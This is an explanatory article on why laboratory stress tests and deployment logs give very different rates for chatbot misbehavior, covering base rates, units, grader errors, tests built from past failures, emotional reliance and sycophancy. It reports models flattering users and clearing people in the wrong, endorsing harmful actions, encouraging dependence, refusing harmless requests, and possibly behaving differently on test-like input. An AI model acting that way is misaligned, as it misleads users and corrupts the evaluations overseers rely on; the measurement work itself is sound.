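# Reconciling laboratory and deployment evidence about AI model behavior

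## Two kinds of evidence and how they can disagree

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chat products that run on such models. Most of what researchers know about how these models behave comes from two kinds of evidence. In a controlled test, researchers choose the prompts and score the model's replies. In a log analysis, they study deployment logs, also called production traffic, which record what real users and a released model wrote to each other.

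Laboratory tests and deployment logs often differ on how often a model flatters its users, refuses harmless requests or responds badly to people who rely on it emotionally. The two rates can differ by a factor of more than a thousand. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance, in part because test settings differ from the real world. Even a very large gap does not show that either figure is wrong, since a test and a log analysis usually measure different quantities.

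### Controlled tests

The tester chooses the prompts and holds the model's settings fixed. These include the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the developer places before every conversation, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. With everything else fixed, the tester can run two models on identical prompts, or change one instruction and rerun the same model, and trace a difference in the replies to that change. A grader, which is a language model with fixed instructions, usually labels whether each response shows a given behavior. The result tends to be a single proportion. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standardized safety tests and found that 79 percent of them use a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only metric.

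Many of these are stress tests, made of prompts the tester chose because they are likely to make the model fail. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes test examples "adversarially selected for high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses" and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

Testers select hard prompts because most bad behavior is rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that GPT-5.1, which OpenAI deployed in November 2025, produced disallowed graphic violence in 11.3 of every 100,000 replies to ChatGPT users. A tester who drew 1,000 of these replies at random would find no cases about nine times in ten, and could hardly tell this model from one that produced such content twice as often. Testing on prompts where earlier models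 failed produces enough failures to count.

### Deployment logs

A log analysis measures prevalence, the share of messages, turns, conversations or users in which a behavior occurs. The analyst needs a sample that represents the traffic as a whole. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates prevalence at the image-sharing platform Pinterest as the share of views that went to content violating a policy. The researchers count views because one post may receive many of them or none. They oversample risky posts to focus labeling on likely violations, then weight each post by the inverse of its chance of selection to remove the resulting bias.

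Chat logs contain private information, so analysts use software to do most of the reading. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. Logs can also reveal behavior that nobody thought to test for, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues point out in *Clio*, which describes Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analyzing logs.

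Privacy rules and technical limits also restrict which conversations an analyst may use. The 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analyzed came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and traffic from outside software that calls the model directly, so the resulting rates describe only the use it covered.

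A stress test examines what a model does in a particular hard situation, while a log analysis measures how often users of one product encountered a behavior over one period, across both hard and easy situations.

### A weighted sum connects them

Suppose an analyst sorts all traffic into situations that do not overlap. Then:

deployed rate = sum over situations of (share of traffic in that situation × rate of the behavior there)

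The shares add up to one. Each share is the base rate of its situation, meaning how common that situation is in ordinary use, before anyone selects cases.

Suppose a model often cites a nonexistent paper when asked for a reference on an obscure point, but users rarely ask for one.

| Situation | Share of traffic | Rate of invented citations | Cases per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an obscure reference | 0.2% | 40% | 80 |
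| Everything else | 99.8% | 0.02% | 20 |
| All traffic | 100% | 0.1% | 100 |

A tester who writes 500 requests for obscure references will see about 200 invented citations and report a rate of 40 percent. An analyst who samples the same model's logs will report 0.1 percent. Both are right, and the 400-fold gap comes entirely from how rarely users make such requests. The log figure can also change without any change in the model. If requests for obscure references doubled to 0.4 percent of traffic, the log figure would rise to about 0.18 percent and the test result would not change.

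A test result is a weighted sum too, with the tester's mix of prompts in place of the users' mix. For each situation *s*, let *w* be its share of traffic, *v* its share of the test, *r* the rate of the behavior in deployment and *t* the rate in the test. The gap between the two figures then splits into two parts:

Σ *v t* − Σ *w r* = Σ (*v* − *w*) *r* + Σ *v* (*t* − *r*)

The sum containing (*v* − *w*) is the part due to the mix of cases. An analyst who knows the traffic shares can remove it by reweighting, which means recomputing the average with each type of case weighted by its share of the target population. Reweighting does not remove the sum containing (*t* − *r*), because that sum reflects different behavior in nominally the same situation. Behavior may differ because testers push harder than users do, because study participants differ from ordinary users, or because the model responds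 differently to input that looks like a test.

Yu and colleagues propose a one-situation version of the sum, which multiplies the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by the prevalence of such prompts in real use. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of the self-harm prompts in one benchmark, and self-harm content made up about 0.05 percent of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The product, 0.022 × 0.0005, is about one failure per 100,000 queries. This calculation accounts for how common such prompts are in real use, but it assumes that *t* = *r*, meaning that the model fails on real self-harm messages as often as on the benchmark's. The result is useful only as an order-of-magnitude illustration, which is how Yu and colleagues present it.

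According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, inferring deployment behavior from test results requires a large enough sample, inputs that represent deployment, and behavior that carries over beyond the particular prompts in the test. Stress tests deliberately use unrepresentative inputs, so their raw failure rates cannot predict how common failures will be in deployment.

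### Conflicts over level, direction and cause

A conflict over level concerns how often a behavior occurs. For example, the violence figure for GPT-5.1 is 11.3 per 100,000 replies in production, but Williams and colleagues list a failure rate of 14.5 percent, about 1,300 times as high, on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. To resolve such a conflict, an analyst has to estimate how common the tested situations are, multiply by the failure rates, and arrive at the production figure. If the model failed equally often on comparable prompts in production, those prompts could make up at most 0.08 percent of traffic. An analyst could check that share in the logs, and a much larger one would mean that the failure rates differ between test and deployment.

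Laboratory and deployment evidence sometimes disagree about whether a new model is better or worse than the last. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing in production fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, while failures on the Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent. With roughly 200,000 conversations sampled from each deployment, the production rates correspond to about 70 and 39 flagged replies, a larger difference than random sampling would ordinarily produce. Across 27 comparisons between successive models, failure rates on the Challenging Prompts moved in the same direction as production rates in 16, with three ties counted as misses.

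Such a reversal can happen without any error. Suppose a new version of the hypothetical model cuts invented citations from 40 to 20 percent on obscure requests but raises them from 0.02 to 0.1 percent everywhere else. The stress test would show the rate halving, while the logs would show a rise from 100 to about 140 cases per 100,000. A shift in what users ask for could produce the same pattern, so comparing logs from before and after the change doesn't isolate the model's effect. To resolve a conflict over direction, a developer needs to run both models on the same representative conversations, use the same grader, and break the change down by situation. If the new model is better in some situations and worse in others, the developer has to decide which situations matter more.

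Conflicts over cause concern whether a product feature produces the behavior or merely accompanies it. Logs of any size are weak evidence on this question because of self-selection, meaning that people choose a product or feature for reasons that also affect the outcome. Phang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's voice mode was associated with emotional conversation on the platform, but the association did not clearly reappear when they assigned people to voice or text. Their randomized controlled trial, in which chance decided who got which version, followed 981 people for 28 days across nine combinations of chat mode and daily task. Phang and colleagues compare the two methods roughly as follows.

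| | Analysis of platform data | Randomized controlled trial |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Natural | May not reflect natural patterns |
| Quantity and cost | Large quantity, free for the platform's owner to collect | Fewer samples, expensive |
| Control over conditions | Only features already available to the public; experiments on users without their informed consent are problematic | Tight control, including over models not available to the public |
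| Knowledge of users | Little demographic information; voluntary surveys suffer from selection bias | Demographics and other characteristics |
| Access to content | Privacy protection rules out some kinds of analysis | Close analysis of conversations, with informed consent |

The strengths in one column largely make up for the limits in the other. When the two kinds of evidence disagree about cause, random assignment resolves the conflict, but only for the people in the trial and the kind of use the researchers assigned. Applying the answer to the platform requires further evidence that its users and their habits are similar enough to those in the trial.

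### What must match before two figures can conflict

Some apparent conflicts disappear when a reader compares the two definitions of what was measured. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. No sample size would make that comparison valid, because the quantities differ. Kaur similarly argues that a harm rate from a test is never a property of the model alone, since a change in prompting, scoring or sampling changes the rate even when the model stays the same. Two figures about model behavior can contradict each other only if they match in six respects.

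- The definition of the behavior. Williams and colleagues track "violence", meaning graphic depictions, separately from "violent wrongdoing", meaning compliance with requests about violent harm. For GPT-5.1 the rates are 11.3 and 19.7 per 100,000 replies, and a loose reader could quote either as the model's rate of violent content.
- The unit. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In their trial, Phang and colleagues marked a whole conversation if any message in it triggered a classifier, which inflates the count for long conversations; the companion paper on the same trial counts by message.
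- The model version. A product name can cover very different models. On one set of difficult mental-health conversations, an automated grader found 27 percent of replies acceptable from an earlier GPT-5 and 92 percent from the GPT-5 that replaced it.
- The system prompt. Developers revise it while a model is in service, and a researcher who reaches the model through a programming interface may not be using the chat product's instructions at all. Yu and colleagues advise testers to record the interface, the date of access and the system prompt.
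- The period. In the data of Williams and colleagues, the median variation in misbehavior rates within a single model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though revisions to the system prompt may account for some of it.
- The grader, including its instructions. OpenAI changed its graders after it first published test results for GPT-5, so Williams and colleagues used recomputed scores to compare that model with later ones.

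Using the same grader on both sides does not quite finish the job, because its mistakes affect rare and common behaviors differently. Let θ be the true rate, *r* the share of real cases that the grader catches and *f* the share of innocent cases that it flags by mistake. Dobi and colleagues give the measured rate as

measured rate = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

If the true rate and *f* are both 0.1 percent, about half of the cases the grader flags are false alarms. If the grader also catches 90 percent of real cases, it would report the invented model's prevalence as 0.19 percent instead of 0.1 percent. It would report the 40 percent test result as 36 percent, shrinking the 400-fold gap to 190-fold. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which raw grader scores overstate low rates and understate high ones.

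An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the measured rate by computing (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). The error rates have to come from material like the main data, because a grader may err more on some kinds of content than on others. Dobi and colleagues estimate theirs on items drawn by the same sampling method as the main data. If a developer has checked a grader only on stress-test prompts, its false-alarm rate on ordinary conversation remains unknown, and false alarms can account for most of the measured prevalence of a rare behavior.

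## Emotional reliance: base rates, units and tests built from past failures

Some people treat a chatbot as a companion, and for a few of them it begins to replace friends and family. OpenAI calls this emotional reliance, and describes the worrying form as "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", well-being or obligations. In October 2025 the company updated ChatGPT's default model to handle such users better, and published figures from ordinary use and from a stress test. The figures range from 0.03 percent to 97 percent, and each measures something different.

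### What OpenAI measured

| Figure | What it counts | Earlier model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | Users active in a given week who show possible signs of heightened attachment | None |
| 0.03% | Messages that show such signs | None |
| 50% to 97% | Replies that an automated grader accepted in the stress test | GPT-5 as of August 15, 2025 |
| Fall of about 80% | Replies in production that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines | GPT-5 as of August 15, 2025 |
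| Fall of 42% | Replies to difficult conversations that clinicians rated undesired (n=507) | GPT-4o |

The first two figures describe users. Neither is a rate of bad behavior by the model, because a message that shows attachment can still receive an excellent reply. The 0.03 percent is the base rate of a situation, and the last three figures describe how the model behaves in it.

The stress test contains more than 1,000 conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the scores more exactly, as 50.7 percent for the August 15 version and 97.6 percent for the October 3 version. The grader checks that a reply contains nothing disallowed by OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence. The production figure counts replies that do not "fully comply" with the company's guidelines, which sounds like a stricter standard. For production, OpenAI published the size of the fall but not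 the starting rate, so a fall of 80 percent could be from 50 bad replies per 100,000 to 10, or from 5 to 1.

The 42 percent figure comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older one. The 80 percent figure has a different baseline, so the 42 percent can neither confirm nor contradict it. The clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and such disagreement shrinks measured differences, as a grader's mistakes do. If each clinician misjudged 15 percent of replies at random, two clinicians would agree about 75 percent of the time. A new model that cut undesired replies from 50 to 10 percent would then appear to cut them from 50 to 22 percent, so a true fall of 80 percent would look like 56 percent. Some of the disagreement is probably about what a good reply is, in which case there is no single true rate to recover.

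In 2026, Williams and colleagues reported absolute rates of bad replies. They found that 12.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 encouraged harmful dependence, and 32.1 from GPT-5.4, an increase they had not forecast. Both rates are surprisingly high compared with the 2025 figures. If 30 in 100,000 messages show attachment and the model mishandles 2.4 percent of them, as the October version did in the stress test, there would be less than one bad reply per 100,000 messages. The comparison is rough because the models, graders and periods differ, and false alarms may inflate the later rates. Still, a model can encourage dependence in a user who has shown no sign of attachment, and a test made only of conversations with attached users would not detect that.

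### Users, messages and weeks

More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025, according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of AI companion apps. At 800 million users, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people a week, while 0.03 percent of messages is three in every 10,000. Both figures describe the same traffic, but 1.2 million people sounds like a public health problem and three messages in 10,000 sounds negligible. The number of people is the better guide to how much support users may need. The share of messages matters more for building a detector, because it determines how many other messages the detector has to pass over for each real case.

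The two shares can also be used to estimate how the messages cluster. Suppose the average user sends 20 messages a week. If messages showing attachment were spread randomly across users, about 0.6 percent of users would send at least one. OpenAI's figure is a quarter of that, which would mean that each affected user sends about four such messages a week. That would fit other evidence that emotional use is concentrated among heavy users. But OpenAI did not publish its rule for counting users, so the lower figure could also mean that it requires more than one such message.

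For other risks, the definition changes along with the unit. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The message figure includes vaguer signs, so the ratio of the two figures doesn't measure clustering. Adding the user figures for attachment, suicidal intent and psychosis or mania gives 0.37 percent, but that total counts some users more than once because they show more than one kind of risk. With 800 million users, between 1.2 million and 3 million people show at least one kind each week.

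A weekly figure of 1.2 million could also mean a yearly total anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of attachment every week, to more than 60 million, if entirely different people did so each week. Only an analysis that follows accounts over time could narrow that range.

### Two studies of Claude, with different definitions

Anthropic has published two estimates of how often people bring personal matters to Claude. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9 percent of conversations as affective, with companionship and roleplay together under 0.5 percent. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6 percent of conversations sought personal guidance. These estimates measure different categories, so they don't show that emotional use doubled in a year.

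| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs, such as counseling, coaching, advice on relationships, companionship or romantic roleplay | Conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives |
| What does not count | Writing tasks, and roleplay with fewer than four user messages | Requests for objective information or general opinions |
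| Sample | About 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 | 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered for unique users to about 639,000 |
| Conversations found | 131,484 | 37,657 |

The two definitions only partly overlap. A lonely user who chats with Claude for company belongs in the first study, but belongs in the second only if the user also asks what to do. The second study also includes users who ask whether to pay off a credit card or take a new job, who often don't fit the first. More than a third of the guidance conversations were about careers or personal finance, and another 27 percent were about health and wellness. Relationships made up 12 percent, or about 0.7 percent of all conversations in the filtered sample.

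Filtering for unique users also changes the unit. Suppose one user has nine conversations about code and another has one about a divorce. Personal matters make up 10 percent of the conversations but involve 50 percent of the users. When the analyst keeps one conversation per person, heavy users lose most of their weight, and the share of guidance conversations can rise or fall without anyone behaving differently. The 2025 study drew conversations at random without this filter. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports at most 1.15 conversations per user in each affective category, so a few very active people did not produce the result, though Anthropic points out that this does not rule out that such people exist.

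The labels are uncertain too. In 2025 three people labeled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and their labels matched the classifier's on the type of conversation 84.3 percent of the time. That is good agreement for categories with unclear boundaries, but how often the classifier flags ordinary requests by mistake is still largely unknown. In a separate check, 86 percent of the conversations that Claude judged emotionally significant also fell into one of the affective categories. Many of the rest were about medical information, dreams or poems, which Anthropic had deliberately excluded.

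Neither study measured reliance. Anthropic did no user-level analysis in 2025 and noted that this made emotional dependency difficult to study. Its 2.9 percent is about a hundred times OpenAI's 0.03 percent, but the figures don't conflict because Anthropic counted affective use, such as asking for advice about a sister, which is very different from the exclusive attachment OpenAI counted.

According to an internal OpenAI document, about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Faisal (2026) relays the figure from a *New York Times* report in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. Interpersonal problems would account for about 7 percent of ChatGPT conversations, ten times the share Anthropic found for relationship guidance. People may well use the two products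 differently, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the definition of life advice, because OpenAI has not released the document, which an employee passed to the newspaper.

### What surveys count

Surveys produce far larger numbers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that 33 percent of 2,028 UK participants had used AI models for emotional purposes in the last year. Eight percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. The category was broad. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Of those who reported such use, most had turned to general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and only 5 percent to a dedicated companion.

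A yearly share of people and a share of conversations can differ greatly without conflicting. If 1,000 people each have 200 conversations with a chatbot in a year, and 330 of them have exactly one conversation about their feelings, a survey would report 33 percent of people, while a log analysis would report 330 of 200,000 conversations, or less than 0.2 percent. The survey's weekly figure of 8 percent is more comparable to OpenAI's weekly 0.15 percent, but the survey counts anyone who sought support or company, while OpenAI counts people whose attachment looks unhealthy.

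The participants were also about to begin a trial in which many of them would talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues matched them to the UK census, but this corrects only for characteristics such as age, not for willingness to join such a trial. People who already enjoy talking to AI may be more willing, which would raise the 33 percent figure.

Other surveys get a figure of about a third by using a different denominator. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 31 percent of people who used language models at least weekly used them for personal and emotional support. Their wording included help with important decisions, which brings it close to Anthropic's category of guidance. About 68 percent of respondents were weekly users, so the figure amounts to 21 percent of the whole sample.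 That is probably still too high for the UK as a whole, because the survey recruited through an online platform and 93 percent of respondents had tried a language model. Enock and Margetts cite an Ipsos survey for the BBC in which only 35 percent of people reported weekly use. If 31 percent of those weekly users also sought this kind of support, they would make up about 11 percent of UK adults.

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of adults who use generative AI. Nearly a third of them had used it for emotional support or other help with mental health, as had almost half of those with severe psychological distress. "A third of people" may therefore mean a third of adults over a year, a third of weekly users, or a third of everyone who uses generative AI, and this is rarely clear from a headline.

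### False alarms when the behavior is rare

False alarms can make up much of the measured rate of any rare behavior, and they also affect OpenAI's estimates of 0.15 and 0.03 percent. The company warns in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It did not publish its detector's error rates, so the numbers below are invented.

Let 0.03 percent of messages truly show heightened attachment. The detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of all other messages. In a million messages:

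| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Show attachment | 300 | 270 |
| Do not show it | 999,700 | about 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 1,270 |

Only about one flag in five is correct. The apparent rate is 0.127 percent, more than four times the true one, although the detector classifies about 99.9 percent of messages correctly. Finding all 300 real cases would move the apparent rate slightly further from the true one, to 0.13 percent. Halving the false alarms would lower it to 0.077 percent. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues tune their graders at Pinterest mainly to avoid false positives. They advise correcting the measured rate when the false-alarm rate is more than about a tenth of it, and here it is nearly eight tenths.

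Counting by user makes the problem worse, because every message is another chance for an error. A user who sends 50 innocent messages in a week has a 4.9 percent chance of setting off this detector at least once. If one flag were enough to count a user, false alarms alone would produce a figure more than 30 times OpenAI's 0.15 percent. To keep false alarms to a tenth of OpenAI's figure, the detector could wrongly flag only about three messages in a million. An analyst can also require several flags, or have a second, more careful grader read the whole conversation.

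False alarms also make real changes look smaller. If attachment disappeared from the traffic, this detector would still flag about 1,000 messages per million, and the apparent rate would fall by only 21 percent. OpenAI measured a fall of about 80 percent in undesired replies in production. By the same arithmetic, at most a fifth of the replies it counted before the update could have been false alarms, unless the new model's style also triggered fewer of them.

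Flags that are wrong under a policy's exact wording may still identify content worth examining. At Pinterest, expert reviewers found that false positives were mostly borderline posts and rarely harmless ones. A message from a lonely person who has plenty of friends might be a similar case. Flagging it would inflate an estimate of unhealthy attachment, but a developer might still want to know how the model replied.

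### Tests built from past failures

According to the addendum, OpenAI built the emotional-reliance test around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". This makes the test hard enough to be useful, but it can also make a new model look better than it is.

Suppose two models each fail on 10 percent of prompts, and their failures are independent. A tester runs the old model on 10,000 prompts and keeps the 1,000 it failed. The new model fails on about 100 of these. The old model fails 100 percent of the test and the new model about 10 percent, so the new one seems 90 percent better. On 10,000 fresh prompts, each would fail about 1,000 times. If the tester had kept the new model's failures instead, the old model would have seemed 90 percent better.

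*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) states the extreme version: as long as a model makes any errors at all, *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues, someone can construct a test on which it scores zero. An absolute score on such a test is therefore meaningless as a measure of ability. Whether the test can still rank models fairly is a separate matter, and it depends on how far the models fail on the same prompts. For two equally good models:

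apparent improvement = 1 − (share of prompts both fail) / (share of prompts the old one fails)

If failures are independent, both models fail on the same 1 percent of prompts, and the apparent improvement is 1 − 0.01/0.10, or 90 percent. If they fail on exactly the same prompts, the apparent improvement is zero. If both models always fail on 5 percent of prompts and their remaining failures are independent, the new model seems 47 percent better. Successive models from one company probably share many weaknesses, which would keep the bias well below its maximum.

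The bias also shrinks if the tester runs the old model again instead of relying on its recorded failures. Replies vary by chance, so a prompt that drew a bad answer once may draw a good one the next time. OpenAI ran the August version on the finished test, and it passed about half the cases. Its recorded failures alone would have given it a score of zero. Running the old model again removes the effect of bad luck, but the test still overrepresents any weakness peculiar to that model.

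Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect on 18 language models. They used each model in turn to filter out the easy questions from four standard tests of language understanding, then ran all the models on what remained. Almost all the models' scores fell. On one test, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, and none scored above 45 percent after the researchers filtered it with the strongest model. Filtering most hurt the model used as the filter. Every model except the weakest, which already ranked last, dropped several places in the ranking on tests it had helped to filter. These were small models that chose among fixed answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots. Filtering also left a larger share of questions on which human annotators had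 disagreed, and a collection of hard emotional conversations could easily have the same fault.

Phang, Chen and colleagues advise testers not to judge a test's difficulty by how the model that helped to make it performs. If a test is built from the failures of models older than both of those being compared, neither is automatically at a disadvantage. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, also come from past misbehavior, yet in the data of Williams and colleagues GPT-5.1 failed more often than GPT-5 in eight of nine categories and tied in the ninth. Building a test from past failures evidently does not guarantee that the newer model will do better.

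Developers can also generate new conversations for each model. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Because the simulated user responds to what the model just wrote, the test does not depend on a fixed list of old failures. But the simulated users are adversarial, so these are still stress tests.

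### The stress tests against production

If building the stress tests from past failures inflated OpenAI's results, undesired replies should have fallen by a larger percentage in the tests than in production. OpenAI published figures for both in three areas. A rise in the test score from 50 to 97 percent, for example, means undesired replies fell from 50 to 3 percent, a 94 percent reduction.

| | Test score, August to October | Fall in undesired replies, stress test | Fall in undesired replies, production |
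|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |

The pattern fits the suspicion rather well. OpenAI had only just built its tests for emotional reliance and for psychosis and mania, around cases that existing models handled badly, and in both areas failures fell more on the test than in production. It had tested for self-harm for longer, and there failures fell slightly less on the test than in production. On two older self-harm tests, scored separately in the addendum, failures fell by 47 and 44 percent, which is even further below the production figure.

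However, a successful update would produce much the same pattern. OpenAI aimed the October changes at distress and reliance, and clinicians helped train the model by writing ideal replies to mental-health prompts. Such training should help most in the difficult conversations where the old model did worst. Failures fell by 95 and 90 percent on the addendum's two new tests and by at most 58 percent on its eleven older ones, but the new tests also covered the areas OpenAI had set out to improve.

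False alarms in production could explain the gaps even if the tests were unbiased. Suppose undesired replies to emotionally reliant users fell by 94 percent in production. If 15 percent of the replies that OpenAI's grader counted as undesired in August were false alarms, and their number stayed the same, the measured fall would be 80 percent. For psychosis and mania, a false-alarm share of 27 percent would reduce a true fall of 89 percent to a measured fall of 65 percent. Neither share is implausible for behavior this rare.

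Other differences have the opposite effect. Along with the new model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. The production figure for self-harm explicitly includes the effects of both the model and these safeguards. The safeguards may have made the fall in production larger than the model alone would have, and in that case the self-harm comparison would conceal a bias in the test. Also, few real conversations resemble those in OpenAI's offline tests, which it describes in the GPT-5.1 system card as typically very long and already containing bad replies from past models.

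Three pairs of rounded percentages cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a new sample could. OpenAI could select difficult conversations from its August traffic based on what users wrote, regardless of how any model had replied, and run both versions of GPT-5 on them with the same grader. If undesired replies fell by clearly less than 94 percent on conversations of similar difficulty, selection on failure would be the likely reason. If they fell by about as much as in the original test, the gap would more likely come from the production measurement or the difference between hard and ordinary conversations.

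## Sycophancy and the pressure applied by test prompts

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or merits warrant. In one laboratory study, 11 language models sided with the user in about half the personal conflicts where other people had judged the user to be in the wrong. In Anthropic's deployment logs, Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of the conversations where people asked for personal guidance. The results differ partly because of elicitation pressure (how strongly a prompt or conversation pushes a model toward the behavior under study) and partly because the researchers counted different things as sycophancy.

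### Laboratory tests built on personal conflicts

Early tests mostly checked whether a model would endorse a user's false belief, such as that Nice is the capital of France. But people who want advice seldom state beliefs that anyone could look up. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, therefore use a broader concept, social sycophancy, defined as excessive preservation of the user's "face", or desired self-image. They gave 3,027 open-ended requests for advice to 11 models, had GPT-4o grade the replies, and compared them with human replies to the same requests.

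| Form of social sycophancy | What the grader looks for | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Emotional support for the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging or vague suggestions in place of clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's premises without questioning them | 88% | 60% |

A model's score on each form is the rate at which it protects the user's face minus the human rate, so a model that does this as often as people do scores zero. Across these requests and 2,000 forum posts by people who had behaved badly, the models protected the user's face on average 45 percentage points more often than humans did.

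The posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and the community votes on whether the writer was at fault. Cheng, Yu and colleagues also used the forum to test for a fourth form, moral sycophancy. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the community had judged not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. They then asked each model for only a verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48 percent of conflicts. The seven open-weight models averaged 62 percent and the four proprietary models averaged 23 percent, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash lowest at 15 percent.

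It is unclear how much of this is deference to the user. When the researchers rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35 percent of pairs, down from 40. The largest Llama model went from 67 to 68 percent. GPT-4o's emotional validation of both sides fell much further, from 69 to 29 percent. The verdicts therefore seem to come largely from leniency toward whichever person's side of the story the model reads, while emotional validation depends more on that person being the user.

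*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured something narrower, namely whether a model explicitly endorses what the user did or plans to do. Its main finding, published in *Science*, is that AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The study used three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Models' endorsement rate | Human baseline |
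|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 48 above the human rate | 39% |
| 2,000 forum posts whose writers the community had found at fault | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a signature | 47% | None |

The 48 appears to be a difference in percentage points, which would put the models at 87 percent on general advice. A relative increase of 48 percent would put them at 58 percent. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, so the headline figure is probably in percentage points too.

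These rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 general advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. Including the neutral replies in the denominator would lower the endorsement rate from 87 to roughly 25 percent on general advice and from 47 to about 10 percent on harmful statements. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but only the rate that includes neutral replies resembles a prevalence.

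### How the choice of dilemmas raises the rate

Cheng, Lee and colleagues kept only forum posts whose writers the community had found at fault, so every endorsement of a writer in those 2,000 posts is a failure. In ordinary use, many people who ask whether they did the right thing are not at fault, and a model is correct to tell them so. If one in five people who ask for guidance were at fault, a model that wrongly cleared 51 percent of them and made no other mistakes would be sycophantic in about 10 percent of guidance conversations. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the example shows that the same model could produce both the 51 percent rate on the forum posts and the 9 percent rate in the logs.

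The form of the posts also applies pressure. The writer is the only witness, tells one side of the story and asks for a verdict, so the model has to contradict the user or be wrong. Selecting posts with a clear community verdict makes it easier to tell when a model has failed, but it excludes the kind of ambiguous situations that people often bring to a chatbot.

The human replies help to separate sycophancy from ordinary conversation. People accept the framing of a request for advice 60 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the models, so most of the models' acceptance is not peculiar to AI. The comparison is less informative for the forum posts, because they were selected so that the human endorsement rate would be zero. Commenters on a forum devoted to blunt verdicts may also be harsher than a friend would be. Cheng, Lee and colleagues got similar results with judgments from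 online crowdworkers, which makes it less likely that the finding depends on how Reddit users judge.

The choice of baseline is fairly arbitrary when there are no human replies to compare against. Cheng, Yu and colleagues also tested 3,777 statements that rest on unsupported assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Models went along with the assumption in 86 percent of cases. The researchers set the baseline at 50 percent, the rate expected by chance, and so reported an excess of 36 points. They also published the results against a baseline of zero so that readers could choose between the two.

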